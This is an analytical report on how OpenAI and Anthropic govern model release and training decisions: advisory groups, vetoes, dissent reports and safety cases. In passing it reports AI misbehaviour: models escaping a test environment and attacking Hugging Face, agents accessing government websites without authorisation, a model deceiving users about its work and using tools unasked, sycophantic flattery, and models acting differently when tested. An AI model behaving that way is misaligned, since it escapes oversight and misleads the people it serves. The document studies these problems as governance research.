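The Safety Advisory Group has a small dual role of its own. Suppose it finds that a filter against cyberattacks is too weak and suggests offering the model only to customers whose identity OpenAI has checked. When staff return with a new Safeguards Report that includes the identity checks, the group is judging its own suggestion. If its members behave like the auditors in the experiment by Gramling and colleagues, they may be a little lenient about the identity checks but no more lenient than anyone else about the filter. The group can ask an independent expert for a second opinion, but does not have to.

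### How much power the advisers have

Under Appendix B of the framework, leadership (the chief executive or a chosen deputy) appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. Leadership also funds the work the framework requires and appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The IIA, by contrast, gives the board the final say over who is chief auditor.

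A member who wants a second term has some reason to avoid annoying leadership. But OpenAI describes the members as leaders from different parts of the company, so most probably have other jobs there, and a successful launch may matter more to them than keeping their seat on the panel.

Leadership can also decide without the group's recommendation. OpenAI says this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Strictly speaking, then, the group advises leadership, though it normally works like a gatekeeper because staff send it their reports before each release that the framework covers.

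Part of this rule is reasonable, because a group that could stop a release just by failing to reach a conclusion would have an unintended veto. But a deadline could prevent that by leaving leadership free to decide if the group had not responded within, say, five working days. As written, the rule also lets leadership decide when the group is ready to respond and leadership would rather not hear it.

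OpenAI keeps a record of the group's recommendation and the reasons for it, and employees may ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for the decision. It does not promise to publish the recommendation. If leadership released a model against the group's advice, an employee could probably find out, but a customer might not.

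The board's Safety and Security Committee comes last. According to Appendix B, the committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Appendix B doesn't mention delaying a release, but OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay one until its safety concerns were addressed. The power to delay is probably more useful than the power to reverse, because OpenAI can withdraw a model from ChatGPT in a day or two but can't undo what people have already done with it. The committee can only use this power if it hears about a problem before the launch.

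### A second framework, and a rewrite that has not appeared

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the first document does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff must write down why and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

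The second requirement helps anyone who reviews the decision later. Suppose staff write that a model is safe to release because hired testers needed at least 40 hours to get past its filter. If a customer gets past it in three hours, both the reviewers and the staff who wrote the justification can see that it has failed.

The new framework does not change who makes the decision. It describes models that "may be approved" without naming who approves them, and refers readers to Appendix B for details. OpenAI (2026) said on the day of publication that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

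On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) both described this as a rewrite. OpenAI gave two reasons for stricter rules. Its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

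No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. In late September the company was working on a related but separate framework for its practices during training. None of the posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November is a new Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards from research through to release, but OpenAI did not present it as a replacement.

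The delay matters because Astra reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI updated the framework. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to make the update before any of its models reached that threshold. It also committed to halting further development of any model that did until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

OpenAI did slow down by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It allowed some work on Astra to continue under stricter security. It also described safeguards for Critical models in separate posts, and arguably kept its word by doing so. But a standard is more convincing when people write it before they know which model it will apply to. If the company in the invented release had chosen its limit of one deletion in 1,000 tasks after seeing the May results, the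 board would have learned much less from it. OpenAI hasn't said who wrote the new requirements for Astra or who approved them.

### The update that OpenAI released and withdrew

Two other decisions also show how OpenAI weighs its testers' doubts. On 25 April 2025, ten days after the current framework came out, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and explained what had gone wrong in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

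The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

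People often like flattery, so the trial might have gone well whether or not the model was flattering its users. That would make it of little use, however many users it involved. Still, it is easy to see why OpenAI gave the results of a large trial more weight than the doubts of a few people who couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that the user trial looks good for 95 per cent of sound updates and 80 per cent of sycophantic ones, because users enjoy those too. A good trial then lowers the chance that an update is sycophantic only from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about half of sycophantic updates and a tenth of sound ones. If they are uneasy about an update that had a good trial, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to about 32 per cent. A vague doubt from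 a few good testers can therefore be more informative than a precise result from thousands of users.

In its account, OpenAI says "we" decided to launch, but does not name the person who made the decision or say whether the testers could take their doubts to anyone senior. Whether the Safety Advisory Group discussed the update is not public.

The framework probably did not require the group to do so. It covers small updates to a model only if they make the model unexpectedly more capable, and sycophancy is not one of the three abilities that OpenAI tracks. The April 2025 version had also just moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled under OpenAI's other policies. The framework probably would not cover the file deletions in the invented release either. Customers could lose a great deal of work, but the deletions fall far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so Appendix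 B would not specify who should decide whether they were serious enough for a hold.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, but did not say who would give the approval. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. This gave testers' impressions more weight.

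### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI was due to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model as planned. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) wrote that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, because it did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company considered the level of deception high.

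The second fault was closely related to one of the model's strengths. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. According to Jain, the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Someone who had spent months making the model more persistent might describe the same test result as a success with minor flaws. Self-review could make a difference in this sort of disagreement about how serious a fault is.

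News reports disagree about how final the decision was. Beaumont writes that OpenAI was delaying the model. Zeff writes that it was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future, more capable models instead. If Zeff is right, this was more than a hold, which would end when the missing evidence arrived. Someone will then have to check that the next model doesn't have the same problem.

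None of these reports names the person who decided to shelve the model. The researchers raised the concerns, and Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. It isn't public whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended shelving the model, whether anyone in leadership disagreed, or whether the board's committee took part.

Appendix B gave the decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a deputy he chose. Nothing in the appendix prevents a chief executive from choosing the head of safety as that deputy. If Altman did so, Jain both advised on the model and decided on its release, which is the most powerful kind of dual role. If Altman or another executive decided on Jain's advice, the case shows that safety staff can persuade leadership. Either way, it doesn't show what happens when safety staff can't persuade leadership.

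### Why the two decisions differ

In 2025 OpenAI released an update despite its testers' doubts, and in 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of them. The company may have learned to take such doubts more seriously, and the 2026 decision is consistent with its promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But the two cases differed in other ways that would also favour caution in the second.

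One difference is the form of the evidence. GPT-4o's testers had an impression, while GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it. Managers find it much harder to dismiss a bad score than a feeling. In Barr-Pulliam's experiment, auditors were also far more willing to report a clear problem than an arguable one. By September 2026, OpenAI also required Astra and similar models to go through what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use them internally. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed that evaluation or a later one isn't public.

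Another is the timing. According to Beaumont, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Industry executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. It would have been embarrassing as well as risky for OpenAI to release a model it knew was worse at staying within its instructions.

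OpenAI could also hold the model back more easily than a company with nothing else to sell. Customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra, and in October OpenAI published safety results for another model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra.

Two decisions are too few to distinguish between these explanations. They are also an unusual sample, because the public tends to hear about releases that went badly or holds that spoiled an announced launch. It might never hear about a quiet three-week delay prompted by a tester's doubt, or about a doubt that leadership dismissed and that turned out to be unfounded. So we can't tell from the public record how often OpenAI's leadership overrides its safety staff, or whether it is usually right to do so.

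### One head for safeguards and assessments

Shortly before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI reorganised the people who assess its most serious risks. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relayed the report.

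OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked for comment earlier. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

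The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and The Next Web notes that nobody disputes this arrangement. The disagreement is partly over whether these people still form a Preparedness team or whether it has been disbanded. Dylan Scandinaro, who used to lead the team, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

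A change of leadership can matter even if the team survives. In May, the *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness separately among the people who could propose changes to it. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether anyone now holds the Preparedness post. If nobody does, one fewer senior person can raise a problem without going through Jain.

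The reorganisation matters for self-review because Jain may oversee both the staff who build the safeguards and the staff who assess the risks that remain. If so, an assessor who finds a weak filter has to tell Jain that another of Jain's teams has fallen short, which is awkward even if the assessor never worked on the filter. Auditors inside a controller's department have a similar difficulty with neighbouring offices.

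A head of safety such as Jain might have chosen the filter, asked for the money to build it and told leadership that it would be ready by October. They would then be judging their own decision when they read the assessment. This is closer to the experiments by Gramling and Plumlee, but neither experiment tested a manager who supervised both sides, so the comparison is only suggestive.

There are also reasons to put one person in charge of both. If an assessor finds a gap, a single head can assign an engineer to it the next day without negotiating with another department, and can't blame that department for a failure. The Next Web points out that a separate central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and that moving risk analysis next to the engineers has worked for other security organisations. Under the old arrangement, the Preparedness team was already judging some of its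 own work if it designed ways to contain the risks it assessed.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reorganisation, with Jain in charge. This counts against the simplest prediction, that a head with both jobs would approve everything. But it was a fairly easy test, because the published faults were in how the model behaved, and the reports don't mention any failure of a safeguard built by Jain's staff. A harder test would be how Jain responded if assessors found, a week before a launch, that a safeguard Jain's engineers had spent six months on didn't work.

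The Safety Advisory Group should be able to correct for any leniency by Jain, but it is hard to tell how independent of Jain the group is. OpenAI says that the group oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader". If Jain is that leader, the same person has a part in the safeguards, the assessments and the process that checks both. The group could reduce the problem by asking an outside expert to test any safeguard that a model's approval depends on.

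### What the critics want

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would make the group's recommendation binding. This would be an obvious protection in a case like GPT-4o's, provided the group had looked at the update and shared the testers' doubts.

Making the group's recommendation binding would also move the group from advising to approving. It already suggests safeguards, so it would then advise on a release, judge whether its advice had worked and decide whether the model could go ahead. The IIA keeps its auditors out of that position. And as long as leadership appoints the members every year, a binding recommendation would protect less than it seems to, because a chief executive frustrated by rejections could appoint people more likely to approve. Changing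 who appoints the members might do more good than making their recommendation binding.

OpenAI says that leadership should be responsible for the final decision and that the board oversees it. That division of labour is reasonable if the board finds out when leadership has rejected a recommendation. But Appendix B does not require the Safety Advisory Group to tell the board when the group thinks managers have accepted too much risk, as a chief auditor would have to. The board's committee can require information from leadership, but leadership made the decision that the committee is reviewing.

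Not For Private Gain, a coalition formed to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company, has raised questions about this committee. OpenAI's two frameworks don't clearly say how long before a launch the committee sees the test results, whether it has its own staff to examine them, or whether it hears from the Safety Advisory Group without leadership present. There is also no public list of releases the committee has delayed, if it has delayed any. If it hasn't, that could be because it found nothing wrong or because it didn't hear about a problem in time.

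Transformer, a publication about AI policy, goes further and argues that no company should make these decisions alone. Better committees would not satisfy this objection, because even an independent board has a duty to its own organisation. Many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not the organisation's customers and have no say in the model's release.

OpenAI agrees with part of this. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. That would give outsiders a role in what this report calls assurance. Whether they should also have a role in approval is a separate question, because a company could still release a model after a government laboratory found a serious fault in it. OpenAI itself decided to slow the release of Astra in August, and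 a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

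## OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for training runs: a written dissent and several vetoes

A model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, so no release decision could have prevented the attack. On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for the earlier decision of whether a training run may continue.

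OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. Ideally, the team running the training would first write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI applies the idea to a model that is still in training.

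Bu (卜) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case has to cover the training itself, the sandbox (a closed-off computer environment where the model works) and the system that monitors the model. When the team has finished it, someone else looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the team has to reply. The safety case then goes to a group of senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

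### A colleague whose job is to disagree

Suppose the company in the invented release is training its next coding model. The training team writes in its safety case that the monitor caught 98 of 100 attempts to get out of the sandbox. The dissenter finds that the engineers who tuned the monitor also wrote the 100 attempts, so the test covered only tricks they had already thought of. The team might respond by asking outsiders to write 100 more. If the monitor catches 70 of those, the dissent has helped the leaders learn that the monitor is less reliable than the safety case indicated.

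The dissent report mainly addresses self-review, in which the people who write the safety case judge their own work. It also reduces social pressure. An engineer who volunteers a doubt the week before a run may look disloyal, but nobody can blame the dissenter for disagreeing.

Making the team reply is useful too. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the company's models went rogue, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If those tests had required a safety case and a dissent report, somebody would have had to answer the employees' concern in writing. But a team can reply that it is short of time and change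 nothing, so much depends on whether the leaders treat a poor answer as a reason to stop.

### Who picks and rewards the dissenter

Bu's wording could mean that the dissent is written by another member of the training team or by someone from a different team. A teammate knows which training tasks the team made in a hurry, but shares its deadline and manager, and probably built part of what the safety case defends. Someone from a different team has less to defend but depends more on what the training team chooses to show them. They may also want the company to have its new model soon, much as the auditors in the sale experiments tended to favour their employer.

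Bu does not say who picks the dissenter or decides how to reward the work. If the leader of the run picks, they can choose someone agreeable, perhaps without meaning to. Someone who wrote a harsh report on the last run may not come to mind for the next one. A dissenter who hopes to join the training team also has the same conflict of interest as the auditors whose companies were preparing them for management.

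The head of safety could instead choose dissenters by rota, and a manager outside the training team could review their work. That manager would need to judge whether the objections were sound, regardless of how the run turned out. Rewarding dissenters for every flaw they found would encourage them to exaggerate small ones.

Dissenters also need to believe that their jobs are safe. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies in October, the week after the company fired them (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. They said the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure of the rules. This is their side of the dispute, and they do not say that OpenAI fired them for opposing a training run. Still, a frightened dissenter could satisfy the guidelines with a report full of minor criticisms.

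### Vetoes held by people who want the run

The company needs the dissent report before a run continues, which makes the dissenter a gatekeeper in the sense used here, but only the senior leaders can stop the run. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that document, argued for giving several groups a veto over risky decisions. It gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but not block it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. It also warned that a company that was not serious about such an arrangement could easily ignore it.

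The veto addresses the risk that other leaders will override the head of safety, who no longer has to persuade them. The head of safety still faces the pressure of being the one person who stops an expensive run, especially one already under way.

The other vetoes probably add less. According to IT Home's (IT之家) *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), research heads and vice presidents are also among the leaders who are responsible for training runs. An executive with a veto over a run might also be responsible for it and want it to go ahead.

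Suppose that a run is dangerous and the head of safety has a 60 per cent chance of vetoing it. If the head of research and the chief scientist each have an independent 10 per cent chance of vetoing it, the chance of at least one veto is about 68 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9). If they would only veto runs that the head of safety had already rejected, the chance stays at 60 per cent. The extra vetoes can also make the head of safety less careful, since two other people will read the same safety case. If that lowers the head of safety's chance of vetoing the run to 50 per cent, the chance of at least one veto is about 60 per cent even if the other two decide independently, which is about the same as having a careful head of safety alone.

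A reluctant veto holder can still be useful. A chief scientist may notice a technical flaw that the head of safety would miss, and colleagues have good reason to listen when someone who wanted a run decides to stop it.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before he quit, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Backups work best when they fail for different reasons, and three executives who read the same document and want the same model by the same date may well make the same mistake.

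The head of safety may also have a conflict if their staff built the monitor that the safety case relies on. Everyone who lets a run continue also has that decision to defend when the finished model comes up for release.

Neither Bu nor IT Home says whether the chief executive can overrule a veto. Jackson (2026) objects in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company should not be the one to decide. The arrangement does not meet that objection, because all the veto holders Bu and IT Home name work for OpenAI.

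### Performance reviews, access and automatic pauses

The leaders responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and IT Home reports that this should count in their performance reviews. This matters because a research leader whom the company rewards only for more capable models has little personal incentive to spend two weeks improving a monitor.

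But a leader who would lose a bonus over an incident has a reason not to classify it as one. According to Bu, the guidelines make this harder by asking for unalterable records of what the models did. Somebody still has to decide which events in those records were serious. The effect also depends on how much safety counts in the leader's review. If safety makes up a tenth of the score and finishing on time makes up half, the leader has a stronger incentive to finish on time.

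Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. This makes it harder for a manager to keep bad news from the board. However, Bu doesn't mention access to the dissent report. A committee that read only the safety case would see the team's argument but not the objections to it.

Being able to check a safety case also doesn't mean being able to stop a run, and the company can withdraw access. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep a promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They feared the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors much less access.

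The guidelines also include a safeguard that does not depend on anyone having the courage to object. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. However, deadline pressure can still lead someone to acknowledge the alert and let the run continue. A new problem that undermines a safety case, such as a security hole, should also trigger a plan to pause every run that relies on that safety case. This requires someone to admit that the safety case no longer holds, and that person may have helped write it.

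### What is in place and what is still an aim

OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its reason was that each new level of ability makes a model more complex in ways that are hard to foresee. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules. Bu's article presents many of the practices as requirements, though OpenAI described them as "initial guidelines".

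Bu and IT Home both report that OpenAI had begun to implement the recommendations and expected to revise them. Neither names a run that a dissent report changed or a leader vetoed. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says some safeguards are already stronger, including the isolation of its research systems, the monitoring of models that use tools during training, and the rules on when staff should escalate a concern.

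The guidelines govern training and do not change the release procedure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed to customers and, in some cases, inside the company.

### The objection that nobody can write a good safety case

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubts that safety cases can restrain a company at all. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it cannot.

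Westover claims that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements", with no agreed method for settling a disagreement. They would also be under great pressure to let the work continue, and might put a visible deadline ahead of a real danger that was hard to demonstrate. The company would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". That could be worse than having no safety case if the approval made the public or the board less watchful.

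In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) helps explain why methods from other industries may not work here. Safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then specify the conditions in which they expect it to operate. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they leave some risks unaddressed. A team that treated the sandbox as the whole system would overlook the surrounding network that a model might escape through. OpenAI's guidelines cover that network too, but specifying the operating conditions is harder. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

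Under OpenAI's guidelines, the people who hold the vetoes are also under pressure to finish the model, whereas the scheme Westover criticises at least gives the judgement to outsiders.

### What a defender can answer

Westover argues in part that blocking only dangerous deployments comes too late, and that it would not stop a rival from stealing a model the company never deployed. OpenAI's safety cases come earlier, before a training run continues. OpenAI also asks staff to secure the research systems, though the main purpose seems to be to stop the model from escaping rather than to prevent theft.

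Defenders of safety cases can also say that a company without them still judges whether its systems are safe but doesn't write that judgement down. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. If a team has written that its monitor will catch nearly every escape, an escape that the monitor misses is evidence against that claim. The dissent report helps when a safety case is complex, because a vice president who can't follow 100 pages of argument can still read about the three points on which the team and the dissenter disagree.

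The defender's best argument may be that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the run, so a strict reviewer should stop any run that nobody can make a compelling case for. Reviewers would approve unsafe work only if they accepted a weak safety case. OpenAI's leaders have shown they can say no by pausing training and shelving a model. But they did so after public incidents or bad test scores, and Westover is worried about dangers that may produce neither.

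Westover wants limits that do not depend on winning an argument, but does not oppose assessing risk. One suggested limit would bar companies from doing AI research with any model less than six months old. A government could impose that limit while companies kept writing dissent reports.

Agreements between companies might also reduce the pressure on veto holders. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. But reviewers would still have to use their judgement, because the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

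To judge whether Westover is right about OpenAI, the number of runs that changed because of a dissent report would be more informative than the number of vetoes. Twenty runs without a veto could mean that the leaders are timid, or that teams fix their sandboxes beforehand because they expect a strict review, and a count of vetoes would not show which. OpenAI could publish the number of changed runs without revealing how it trains its models.

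## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: a named officer and review councils

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed its risks well enough. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out its policy on catastrophic risk. In October 2024 Anthropic gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on committees of senior staff, which it calls councils.

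Anthropic sets out its rules in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary document that it first issued in 2023 and has revised eight times. This section describes version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, so it would not cover the file deletions in the invented release, and neither would OpenAI's rules.

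### From a draft to a decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It sets out what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff with expertise in each subject assess the risks and write the draft. Anthropic then asks other employees, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence.

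The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop or deploy models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust was created so that people with no financial interest in Anthropic would choose some of its directors.

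Sending the comments with the report is a useful protection. In the earlier example, the head of product cut an engineer's warning before the document reached the board. Under Anthropic's procedure, a reviewer's objection should reach the board even if the people who wrote the report disagreed with it. But the board receives the objection after the two executives have approved the report, when the company may already have acted on their decision.

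The board and the Trust have to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models pose much the same danger. A company in a race will find that argument easy to believe, so it makes sense to have someone outside management check it. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the case relies on the argument enough to require this approval, but initially it is probably the same two executives.

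In April 2026, the Trust also gained the powers to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Approving the reviewers resembles an audit committee's control over who audits a company. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for income.

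Anthropic sets no comparable conditions for the employees who review a draft. The policy does not bar someone who built a safeguard from commenting on how well it works. In practice, Anthropic has given several of these reviews to its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for faults in the company's safety work. This partly addresses the self-review problem, but the team's members still work for the company whose models they assess.

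### The officer's other duties

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and also proposes changes to the policy, decides what it means in doubtful cases, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough money and staff, and receives complaints that someone has broken the policy.

Some of these duties involve judging the officer's own earlier work. Suppose the officer rewrites the definition of a dangerous capability in April and decides in July that a new model falls just short of it. If an employee complains in September that the decision was wrong, the officer might have to consider whether the complaint has merit.

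Anthropic has partly provided for this. Employees can complain to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This is close to the audit of approvals that a safety team with a veto would need, but it does not check whether the decisions themselves were good.

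The policy omits most of what the IIA would want to know about the officer's position, including who appoints and dismisses the officer and who sets the officer's pay. It also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Both must approve a Risk Report, so the officer can presumably veto it. How effective that veto is depends on whether the officer could use it without losing the job.

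A co-founder is harder to push out than an ordinary employee, which is an argument for giving the job to someone like Kaplan. But co-founders usually own a lot of shares, and a chief science officer is partly responsible for the research that produces the models. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest stock market flotation on record, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A less senior officer with no shares would have less to gain or lose from the decision, but might find it harder to refuse the chief executive.

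### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates the safety measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow alone.

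Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful company might not make the world safer. If the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Two promises to delay remain, both about models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

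Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will wait until there is a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but can stop sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument for their own. In that case, it will wait until it matches their safeguards.

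Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In such a race, the decision depends on the judgement of the chief executive and the officer, and perhaps of the board and the Trust. In 2025, an officer who wanted a pause could point to a written commitment, much as a project controller can point to a contract. Now the officer may have to win an argument about what rivals are likely to do, so the officer's independence matters more.

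One reasonable defence of the change is that outsiders are better off knowing in advance if a company would probably break a promise under pressure. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) also made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. It had always been free to do so, and that freedom doesn't oblige it to pause.

Critics also worry about how often the thresholds change. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects AI companies to change a threshold or get around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

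Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications. It said it made the July change because the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to put into practice. If it reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it, the attempt failed, because on 10 November the company said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain".

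### A risk report that its reviewers disputed

Anthropic tried this kind of review in 2025, before its policy required it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's best models, might take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic also published an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, two members of its Stress-Testing team, and an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

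Both sets of reviewers agreed with the conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the exercise, the lead author said the internal team had seen all the same information and disagreed with some of the framing.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a detailed example of such an objection. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plot, citing as support that people could easily trick it into ignoring its instructions. METR replied that this was very weak evidence of unreliability, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

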